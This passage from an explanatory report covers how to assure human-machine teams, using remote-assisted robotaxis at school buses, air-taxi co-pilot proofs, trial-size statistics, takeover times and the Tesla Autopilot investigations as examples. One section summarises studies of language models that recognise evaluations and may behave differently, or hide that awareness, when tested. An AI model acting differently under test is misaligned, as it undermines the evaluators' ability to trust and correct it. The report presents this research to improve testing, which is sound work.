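A precise version of the top claim for the bus might be: "During the next school term, within the stated operating domain and with the current software, the cars will pass a school bus with active signals in at most 10 of every 10,000 encounters with one."

SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so someone still has to choose the threshold. SACE's account of the debate shows how hard it is to agree on one. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

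Suppose that the cars ask an agent about 500 of every 10,000 buses with active signals. The engineers can then share out the ten permitted failures:

| Claim | Permitted failures per 10,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking:** the car rarely passes an active bus without asking | 4 | Staged encounters; searches of recorded drives |
| **View and delay:** signals that start after the agent's picture rarely lead to a pass | 2 | Logged delays; staged signal changes |
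| **Answer:** agents say "no" to at most 8 of the 500 active buses | 4, together with the next claim | Agents' answers to scenes with a known truth |
| **Response:** the car refuses to act on at least half of those wrong answers | | Replays in which testers insert a wrong "no" |
| **Staffing:** the other claims hold in the busiest hour | None of its own | Shift records; queue lengths; trials at peak load |

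The claim about asking accounts for four of the ten failures, and better agents cannot eliminate any of them. A company that tested only its agents would miss this part of the risk.

The second claim has to account for the total delay. If a still picture takes one second to arrive, the agent takes 15 to answer, and the car takes two to move off, the car acts on a view that is 18 seconds old. Live video would help, as would a rule that answers expire after a set time.

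The third claim depends partly on the wording of the question. A "no" might mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is a school bus with its signals off. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that get stuck, argues that developers must formalise remote guidance so that the car can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. Two separate questions would be clearer. The agent also needs a way to say "I can't tell", because an agent who cannot see the stop arm would otherwise have to guess. The car should treat that answer as a "yes".

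The car can reduce the effect of the agents' mistakes by checking its own view before moving. If it rejects half of eight wrong answers, only four lead to passes.

Staffing has no share of its own because it affects the other claims. If 12 questions arrive each minute and each takes 15 seconds to answer, they would keep three agents constantly busy. With only three on shift, the queue would tend to grow for as long as the rush lasted. With four, a standard queueing model with random arrivals predicts that about half of the questions would still have to wait. The case therefore needs a rule for late answers, and the obvious one is that the car stays where it is.

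The five claims do not cover a wrong "yes", which keeps the car stopped in the road and might block an ambulance. That hazard needs its own top claim.

### Evidence, and what a proof can add

Much of the evidence for the bus comes from trials, and how many trials a claim needs is a separate question. Other evidence can come from proof. For example, an engineer might prove that the software never lets the car move off before receiving an answer to its latest question.

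In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to an air-taxi pilot with a software co-pilot. They described the pilot, the co-pilot and the aircraft's sensors in AADL, a standard language for modelling systems, and wrote down what each component guarantees to the others. A tool called AGREE then checked whether these guarantees together imply the properties they wanted the team to have.

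In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The co-pilot detects that the GPS position differs from the readings of two other position sensors and alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees with the alert. One of the properties allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor had only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment before. AGREE proved this property, but only by assuming that the pilot answers every alert. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose a specification on a person.

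Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, dropped the assumption in a later version of the model. Two properties failed when the modelled pilot did not respond. One was simply the expectation that the pilot would respond. The other was the rule about unreliable sensors, for which the tool produced a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The pilot does not respond, and in the second step the unreliable sensor is still in use. In their simulator, the co-pilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds.

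This kind of analysis is good at finding missing rules. Proof and simulation together exposed nine errors in the 2021 project, including one where a co-pilot recommended switching to another sensor without checking that it worked. The proofs needed checking too, because one wrongly declared variable had made false properties pass.

The analysis cannot show that the pilot is right. If the pilot wrongly insists that a broken sensor is fine, the model still satisfies its rule. The proof establishes that the aircraft follows the pilot's decision, but it doesn't cover how often faults are detected. CRUSER, the naval robotics consortium, says no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. The air-taxi work does this only for a few rules about sensors, and only by assuming how the pilot behaves,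 so CRUSER's criticism still applies to most of the properties that matter.

Evidence about human behaviour is thin even in aviation, where assurance is long established and strict. Aircraft makers have to state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two SAE committees to address human considerations in safety assessment. According to Neogi and colleagues, the industry still has no settled guidance on what justification manufacturers need for their expectations of the crew. They add that a design should not rely on the pilot to handle a fault if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or skill to do so.

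### Reasons the argument could fail

Someone must now challenge the case by looking for reasons to doubt its claims. Bloomfield and colleagues call these reasons defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an audit finding that agents miss 5% of active buses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

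The bus case has a serious undercutting defeater. Suppose agents missed only 1% of active buses in a trial where half of the scenes showed active signals. On the road, perhaps one question in 20 concerns an active bus, because the cars also send questions about parked buses and buses with their lights off, so agents will come to expect a "no". An agent who always says "no" would be right 95% of the time and would miss every active bus. The trial therefore has to match the real mix of scenes, and the company has to report errors on active buses separately.

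Another defeater is that the car's own check may fail when the agent does, because both use the same cameras and a tree can hide the stop arm from both. If the car refuses only one in ten of the agents' wrong answers, instead of half, eight wrong answers lead to 7.2 passes. The total rises from 10 to 13.2 per 10,000 encounters and the top claim fails, although the agents are no worse. Testers who insert wrong answers at random would probably miss this, because they would mostly choose scenes in which the bus is in clear view.

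The engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim, and they record both the defeater and the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They tested parts of their templates in workshops with defence staff and outside experts, whose job was to find defeaters.

No accepted method exists for adding up the remaining doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence a research topic, and expect that in many cases assessors will simply judge that the doubts no longer matter. Their templates also leave the human's role and the evidence about it to future work, but these make up most of the case for the bus.

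### Keeping the case current

An assurance case describes one version of a team. In the bus example, new software, a different camera, a reworded question or a new staffing contractor could each invalidate a claim. The engineers should write down in advance which claims to recheck after each kind of change. Rewording the question, for example, would require them to recheck the claim about answers but not the measured network delays.

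Many applications depend on AI models that another company maintains and may update without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They propose linking the safety case's claims to live measurements. They also separate three roles: developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party checks it, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that others can compare them.

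For the bus, auditors could review recordings of every "no" answer each week and count the wrong ones. Times when a car never asked are harder to find, because the recordings contain no question to mark them. Reports from outside the company help find these. In Austin, for example, the school district has reported several incidents of driverless cars passing its buses. If a count exceeds its limit, the safe response is to make the cars wait at every suspected school bus until the engineers have repaired the assurance case.

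SACE covers only the work before deployment and leaves safety management once the system is in service to other guidance. The Adelard templates cover both, with one branch of the argument for the system as delivered and another for the system as it changes.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that the method invites confirmation bias. The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to deploy the system, and they begin with the conclusion that it is safe and then collect evidence for it. Critics also object to the amount of paperwork, which can reassure managers who have not read it. SACE alone has 31 activities, most of which produce a document.

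Both complaints describe real risks, and the usual response has three parts. The first is to have independent people challenge the case. SACE suggests that a qualified person who did not work on the analysis review the list of hazards, and Lee and colleagues assign the checking to a separate body. In the bus example, an independent team could have a budget for staging encounters that it expects the cars to fail.

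The second part is a record of doubts, or defeaters. Listing them shows readers where to challenge the case, and a case that lists none looks suspicious. Bloomfield and colleagues name personal bias itself as a possible defeater, but they treat methods for reducing it as outside the scope of their study. The remedy is sensible, though they do not show that it works.

The third part, narrower claims, seems the strongest. A week of recordings could refute the claim that agents say "no" to at most 8 of 500 active buses, whereas "remote assistance is safe" is too broad to refute. Narrow claims also reduce paperwork, because documents irrelevant to them can be dropped. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, argues that collecting the documents that standards require is no longer enough to justify a release. It recommends developing the safety argument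 alongside the design, while the argument can still change the product.

None of this makes up for missing knowledge about people. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) condensed decades of practice in human organisations, software and AI into 20 principles and presented them to a workshop of experienced assurance practitioners. The participants named human-autonomy teaming as a critical gap, along with data governance and explainability. The workshop tested only whether the principles looked right to practitioners, so it is evidence of professional opinion, not of how well assurance works. But that opinion matches the state of the methods. Some of the older principles for assuring human organisations also fit AI more directly than the software principles did, so some of the missing guidance may come from the way organisations already train, check and supervise people.

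## How much evidence does a claim about the team need?

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends mostly on how rare the failure is. A company could test in a day whether its remote agents recognise a school bus with active signals at least 95% of the time. Showing that a driverless car kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The strength of evidence about people also depends on how many took part, how closely the test resembled their job, and what has changed since.

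### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Which failures are possible; whether the software always follows a stated rule | How often people make mistakes |
| Simulation | How the machine behaves in a great many situations, including dangerous ones | Whatever the simulated world or the simulated person lacks |
| Trials with people and planted machine errors | Detection rate, false override rate and response time | How people behave after months in the job, or when they expect no test |
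| Field exercises | Whether the team copes with real equipment, weather and fatigue | How often rare errors occur, because exercises are short |
| Staged release | How the team performs in real use, while few people are exposed | Harms too rare to show up in the early stages |
| Monitoring in service | Trends, and failures that nobody foresaw | Errors that nobody notices |

No single stage of testing is enough to support a claim about a team. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a guide that recommends testing each component alone, as part of the system, with users, and in operational settings. Some faults lie in the interactions between components, so a good result at one stage does not remove the need for the next.

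Simulation can cover far more situations than tests on a road or a firing range, but simulating many cases does not make them representative. An autonomous system can meet too many combinations of sensor readings, memory contents, missions and possible actions to test them all, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The paper explains that random sampling does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use. The number of combinations grows even faster when a person shares the work. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding the conditions in which a machine decides badly than for estimating how often it will do so.

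Simulation is a poorer substitute for real people than for real roads. Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that could guide the design of the interface between a person and an autonomous system, so they call for early experiments with real operators or close surrogates. They also want testers to record how both the person and the machine reach decisions. Without these records, testers may see that the team made a wrong decision but not whether the machine got the scene wrong or the person misunderstood the machine.

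Trials with planted errors are the most direct measure of how well a supervisor judges the machine's outputs. Testers replace some of the outputs with wrong ones, leave the others alone, and count how many of each the person rejects. Without planted errors, testers would need about 5,900 cases to collect 59 errors from a machine that errs in 1% of cases. Planting errors saves time but makes them more common, which can make the person more alert than usual. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones, including those that are hard to spot.

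Field exercises can suggest which errors to plant. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, researchers joined soldiers on exercises with real equipment and recorded problems in how the soldiers and systems worked together. They then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Exercises can reveal problems that nobody in a laboratory would have thought of, and a virtual copy lets researchers repeat them often enough to measure them.

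### What to measure

Five measures matter for most teams:

- the detection rate, reported separately for each type of error, because a good average can hide a type that nobody catches;
- the false override rate, which testers can measure only if the trial includes plenty of correct outputs;
- response time, including the slowest responses, since agents who average 15 seconds may still take 40 seconds over one question in 20;
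- workload, which operators can rate themselves or testers can infer from performance on a second task;
- whether reliance follows the machine's actual reliability.

The last of these requires testers to vary the machine's reliability. Suppose software marks 99% of buildings correctly in clear weather and 80% in haze. An officer who accepts 97% of the marks in clear weather and 96% in haze is barely adjusting to the difference, regardless of what they write about trust in a questionnaire.

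MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, starts earlier, with what users need from the machine. It arranges the research under ten themes, including predictability, directing attention and calibrated trust (trust that matches what the machine can do). It also provides an interview method called the Knowledge Audit and instructions for planning data-collection sessions with users. These interviews produce design requirements, not error rates, so a tester still has to turn each requirement into a measurement. If users say they need to predict what the machine will do, the tester could pause a trial, ask operators what the machine will do next, and count the correct answers.

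The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) offers testers one framework for integrating a system's technical parts and another for human-systems integration, the fit between a system and its users. It also asks whether programmes have feedback loops that use evaluation results to refine the system. For specific measures, testers can consult *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, an IDA briefing by Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021).

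These documents do not provide a settled method. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Defense Department guidebook on testing during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test early, before redesign becomes expensive. But its companion volume, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Singh and Szajnfarber likewise observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testing has concentrated on the machine and neglected how it fits in with its operators.

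Test pilots have long rated the pilot and aircraft together, with tools such as the Bedford scale for workload. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), these ratings depend partly on the pilot's skill, alertness and judgement, and nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for aircraft with AI. A rating of the whole team is useful, but an excellent test pilot can make a poor system look acceptable. The measures also need to cover how the team responds to surprises. The National Academies describe a method that tracks the people and the machine before, during and after a simulated disturbance, but they judged in 2022 that such methods still needed development and validation.

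### From 59 trials to 283

Suppose the company wants to show, at 95% confidence, that its agents correctly identify at least 95% of active buses. If their true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The test is long enough once this chance falls below 5%. For a required accuracy *R* and a confidence level *C*, the number of trials is

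*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Here, ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, so the agents need 59 correct answers without a miss. Agents who fall short of 95% accuracy would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The chance that agents who pass are good enough also depends on how good they were likely to be before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The claim about answers in the bus company's assurance case is stricter. It allows 8 wrong answers on 500 active buses, an accuracy of 98.4%, so supporting it requires 186 trials without a wrong answer.

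A test that allows no misses also fails many good agents. An agent whose true accuracy is 98% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. The company can support the same claim with a longer test that allows one miss in 93 trials or four in 181. An agent who is 98% accurate has a 70% chance of passing the 181-trial test.

Whichever test the company chooses, it has to set the rules beforehand and report every attempt. An agent with a true accuracy of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test once, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

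All these numbers assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true of people. An agent who doesn't know what a folded stop arm looks like will miss it repeatedly. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which a sample has to grow when results come in clusters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

*m* is the number of trials per agent, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same agent. *ρ* is 0 if an agent's results are no more alike than those of different agents, and 1 if each agent is either always right or always wrong. With 20 trials per agent and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The company then needs about 283 trials (59 × 4.8) and 15 agents. For the stricter claim in the assurance case, it needs about 893 trials and 45 agents.

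The figure of 283 is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an average, not the chance that nobody misses. The exact number depends on how the misses are spread among the agents. If about a fifth of the agents make all the misses, 13 agents with 20 trials each are enough. If accuracy varies more smoothly (following a beta distribution, a common model), 8 are enough. The correlation is a larger uncertainty. If it is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the approximate requirement rises to 507 trials. The company has to estimate the correlation from earlier data because it can't do so from a test in which nobody misses.

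Testing more agents is more efficient than testing the same agents for longer. With three trials per agent, the design effect falls to 1.4 and the requirement to 83 trials, so thirty agents would be enough. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand trials with one agent are worth only about five independent ones. The scenes need variety for the same reason. If every agent judges the same 20 photographs, the test shows how well agents in general judge those photographs, but it provides much less evidence about how well they judge school buses.

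If the trial matches the real mix of questions, in which perhaps one in 20 concerns an active bus, each agent has to answer 400 questions to get 20 about active buses. At 15 seconds each, that takes 100 minutes, which a company can easily spare.

### Why testing cannot show that deaths are rare

The same formula gives a very different answer for deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial. *R* is then the chance of driving a mile without a death, or 0.9999999891. For a number so close to 1, ln(*R*) is almost exactly the death rate with a minus sign, so at 95% confidence

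*n* ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it allows no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and a fleet twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering it without a death. After a single death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

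More informative claims require even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. By their method, showing that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is safer at all would take about 5 billion miles. Claims about more common harms require far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support a claim that a fleet matches that rate.

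A large commercial fleet can eventually drive the distance needed, but only by exposing the public to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. RAND notes that a short road test, like the one for a driving licence, could show that a car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. Examiners can learn more about a person from such a test, partly because they can assume ordinary human perception and judgement.

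Other industries use analysis to support claims about very rare failures. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of military systems that contain explosive or other energetic materials, which armed forces field after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million or 30 million trials, respectively, without a failure.

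Engineers can do something similar for a team by splitting a rare harm into more common events. Suppose the cars pass an active school bus in at most one of every 1,000 encounters, and one such pass in 10,000 injures a child. Injuries then occur at most once in 10 million encounters. Testing the injury rate directly would take about 30 million encounters, but testing the passing rate takes about 3,000. The chance that a pass injures a child could come from data on how children cross the road near buses.

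The multiplication is valid only if the second figure describes the passes that these cars actually make. Wrong passes may be most common at crowded stops, where people block the view of the stop arm, and which also have the most children in the road. Splitting the claim makes it testable, but the argument then depends on knowing where the failures occur.

### Updates, turnover and monitoring

Test results hold only for the version tested, so Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would have to keep the same software for 12.5 years. A maker that released a new version every month and tested each one from scratch would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

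In practice, engineers have to argue that some of the old evidence still holds. This is easier if they have decided in advance which changes require repeating the assurance process, as Robbins and colleagues recommend. Updating the machine can also invalidate evidence about people who have not changed, because supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A company that improves its software should therefore measure that share again.

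Staff turnover changes the team more gradually. Suppose the agents in the trial were 97% accurate, but 40% of them leave within a year and their replacements are 90% accurate. Average accuracy falls to 94.2%, below the claimed 95%, although nobody has changed the software, the question or the training manual. The company can prevent this by making every new agent pass a test before answering live questions, or by including a realistic number of recent recruits in the original trial.

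Monitoring in service can catch such changes if somebody has set a threshold. A company that expects one wrong answer a week will see three or more in about one week in 12 by chance, so three in a week is weak evidence of a problem. Five or more would occur by chance in about one week in 270 and would justify an immediate investigation.

Monitoring also needs data on how often the system is used. US rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive or whether a human driver was on board for those miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute. An outsider can therefore calculate a crash rate only if the company volunteers its mileage.

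### Operators and models that recognise a test

People usually take more care when they know someone is watching. An agent in an announced trial may zoom in on every picture and take a few extra seconds, but not do so in normal work. The detection rate measured in the trial would then be higher than the rate in normal work. One remedy is to add recorded scenes to the agents' normal queue, without sending the answers to any car. Agents can be told that some scenes are recordings, but not which ones. If each agent saw one recorded bus per shift, 30 agents would complete the 83 trials calculated above in three shifts.

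A similar problem affects teams whose machine is a large language model, such as a planning assistant. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to measure how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They compiled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors.

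Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure whether models can recognise a test when prompted, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it treats simulated actions as having no consequences.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that stated they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. This correlation might arise because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and prompt refusals. The paper also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested altered how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated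 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. It also cites a finding that models' ability to recognise a test varies independently of their ability to act on that recognition.

Testers who search a model's written reasoning for the word "test" and find nothing cannot conclude that the model did not know it was being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. All six represented the difference between test prompts and real ones internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it knew. The prompts that the models represented as most test-like were barely more likely to produce such a sign. *Towards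 Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and describes it as likely that they sometimes knew without mentioning it.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one of the most advanced models because the model so often produced statements that it was being tested.

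These studies concern language models, so they are not evidence that steering software or an image classifier behaves differently under test. Where the machine is a language model, it is mainly the measured error rate, *e*, that is in doubt. Testers control the planted errors, so they can still measure how many a person catches. But if the model errs in 1% of test cases and 2% of real ones, a reviewer whose detection rate stays the same will miss errors twice as often in real use as in the test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Testers can also build their cases from records of real use, then compare the error rate in the test with the rate in service.

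## What has been learned from cars that a driver must supervise?

A person supervising an automated car must notice a failure that may occur only once in thousands of miles and correct it within seconds. At Level 2, safety depends mainly on the driver's attention to the road. At Level 3, it depends on how quickly a driver who has been reading or watching a film can respond to a takeover request.

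### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually time a takeover from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. But the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in their 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*.

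Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so the slowest drivers matter most. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution (a common model for data with a long tail of high values), about one driver in 23 would need more than eight seconds and one in 80 more than ten. These times cover only the first action, and steadying the car can take much longer.

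Giving every driver a very early warning is only a partial solution. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat such a warning as a false alarm. They suggest adapting the warning to the driver and the situation, though this requires the car to predict which drivers will be slow to respond.

About 96% of the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, which may make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, the researchers explained Level 3 to participants and gave them a training run before the experiment, in which they had eight seconds to respond to each request. The meta-analysis found that people respond faster if they have already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Most participants spend less than an hour with the system, whereas an owner might go months without a request.

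Simulators can also bias results the other way, because people perceive less risk in them, as *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) notes, and may not hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But those reports came from trials of prototypes, in which test drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so they are little help in predicting how quickly a commuter watching a film would respond.

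Experiments on public roads are useful but small. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) used a car that appeared to drive itself while a person secretly controlled it. With the car apparently driving itself, the 30 participants looked at the road less and looked away for longer at a time than when they drove manually. When a takeover request came, they looked at the instrument display instead of the road ahead. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), 30 participants received each of four requests after only five or six minutes of automated driving, so the experiment does not show what happens after an hour.

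Level 2 systems often make no takeover request, so the driver's response can't be timed from one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

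Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a car keeps closing until it has braked enough. Emergency braking therefore needs to remain available throughout the takeover. The recordings include only drivers who took over, so Wang and Zhou could not count the failures that drivers missed.

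### Autopilot from 2016 to 2024

The most detailed public record of failed supervision concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. The agency cited that finding in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a later death in Tempe, Arizona.

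NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
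| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded by NHTSA | 377 | 15 |

NHTSA excluded 377 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. The common description "nearly 1,000 Autopilot crashes" is therefore too strong.

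The frontal crashes are the best evidence about supervision. For 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path, much as one had in Williston seven years earlier.

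These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that could operate in so many conditions, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and switched its own steering off if they succeeded, whereas competing systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

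When a driver accidentally overrode Autopilot, its cruise control could stay on while its steering was off. NHTSA studied 55 crashes that happened in this state in detail, and 43 of them came less than five seconds after the override. These drivers may have believed the car was still steering.

NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes shows that a driver could pass Tesla's attention checks and still fail to respond to a hazard that had been visible for ten seconds. Because the review did not cover cases in which drivers successfully corrected the system, it cannot show how often drivers catch its errors or whether Autopilot makes crashes more common.

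In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The five-part remedy included an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the control stalk. NHTSA explained in a letter to Tesla that, with this option, an accidental steering override would also switch off cruise control, but this protected only drivers who chose the option.

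NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had worked. The agency cited 20 crashes of cars that had received the remedy, its own preliminary tests, and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

The 20 crashes are compatible with either a successful recall remedy or a poor one. They fell into NHTSA's three main categories, which had accounted for 216 crashes in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall began, the 20 crashes amounted to between four and five a month. This lower rate is not enough to show that the remedy worked, because cars received it at different times, crash reports arrive late, and NHTSA gave no mileage for the cars that had it.

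### Full Self-Driving and the courts

Tesla's Full Self-Driving can do more than Autopilot, such as follow a route through city streets, but the driver must still supervise it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars with the system after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports of cars running red lights and driving against traffic. According to a Xinhua news agency article reprinted in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The second investigation was a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall but does not establish that the cars are defective.

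A supervisor may have little time to intervene when a car misses a red light. At 40 mph, a driver who brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to begin about 53 metres before the line. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 23 metres. The supervisor therefore has 1.7 seconds between the point where the car should have started to brake and the last point where hard braking could stop it in time. Waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up some of that time.

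Courts have begun to decide how much responsibility the manufacturer bears. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver had turned on Autopilot and bent down to pick up his phone when the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

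The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict against Tesla or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive damages would discourage useful innovation. The verdict shows that telling drivers to supervise may not protect a manufacturer from liability, though it does not measure how safe Autopilot is.

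Fatal crashes continued in 2026, and outsiders often cannot tell what caused them. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla using driver assistance had crossed into oncoming traffic and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths from federal filings. The public records contained redactions in both cases.

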